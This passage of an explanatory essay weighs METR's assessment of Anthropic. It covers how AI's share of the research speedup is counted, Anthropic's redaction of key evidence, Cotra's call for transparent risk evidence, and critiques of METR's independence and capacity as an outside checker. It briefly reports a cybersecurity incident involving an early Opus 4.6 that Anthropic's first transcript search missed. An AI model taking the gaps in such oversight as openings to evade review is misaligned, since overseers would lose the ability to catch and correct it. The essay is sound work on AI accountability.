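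Part of the disagreement may be about which causes of the acceleration to count. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If progress doubled, that would mean AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If every cause counts, the figure is 2. A company that sets a numerical threshold should state in advance how it will calculate the number.

### What readers have to take on trust

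METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that could "accelerate other AI developers".

The reason is plausible, because evidence about why research has sped up could also help competitors speed up theirs. If other developers copied the methods behind the speedup, the whole industry might move faster, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it should slow down. METR had accepted a similar reason for the much smaller redactions in 2025.

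These redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Readers can't infer the motive from what is missing, because a company worried only about safety might well remove the same paragraphs as one worried only about profit.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It did so at the top of the assessment, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's right to disclose redactions resembles the one Apollo Research has at OpenAI, and goes beyond California's rules, which require developers to describe redactions in their own documents.

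Readers therefore know roughly where the gap is, but they still have to trust that METR judged the hidden evidence well. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep speeding up.

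Even the published part depends on data that outsiders can't collect. Results from models used only inside Anthropic make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still make that argument.

Cotra (2026) had described the underlying problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

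She sees three benefits. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy the good ones. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

The November assessment falls well short of this standard. Readers can see that METR reached an uncomfortable conclusion, but they can't tell whether it was right about the evidence that mattered most. Cotra concedes that redactions make full transparency impossible and that METR did not publish the prompts it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

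Anthropic might have refused such deep access if it had expected METR to publish everything. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the assessment was valuable enough to justify them. He also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, which would let someone other than METR examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Another option would be to release the redacted parts after a year or so, when they would be less useful to other developers.

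### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who also co-wrote the 2023 critique of Stanford's transparency index, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

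Gyges' most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The financial ties are less direct. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

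None of this proves that METR softened a finding, and Gyges wrote before the two autumn reviews. METR has since called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, suggested that the company may have crossed its own threshold, and told readers how much of the best evidence was missing. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left out at least one of these. Social ties could still subtly affect which questions METR asks or how readily it accepts an explanation from someone its staff know.

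People also move between the two organisations. In September, Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join METR. Someone who has worked on safety at Anthropic knows where to look for problems, but will also be assessing former colleagues. METR could reduce this conflict of interest by disclosing which reviewers used to work at the company under review and excluding them from the final judgement.

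Gyges' point about staffing is harder to answer. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. That may be enough to investigate one question in depth, but not to check everything Anthropic does. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has money to grow. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but companies will want to know that it can protect what they share.

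A small evaluator can still bring problems to light. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, Anthropic found a set that its own search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR's request led to the discovery before its staff had read the material. But METR was relying on Anthropic to find the right transcripts, and the company's first search had been incomplete.

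Gyges' last objection is that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Anthropic can stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Like OpenAI's testers, METR therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company it reviews. METR's right to disclose redactions helps readers judge a particular review, but it does not guarantee another one. A binding contract would help if it limited the grounds on which Anthropic could end METR's access and allowed METR to tell the public if Anthropic did so.
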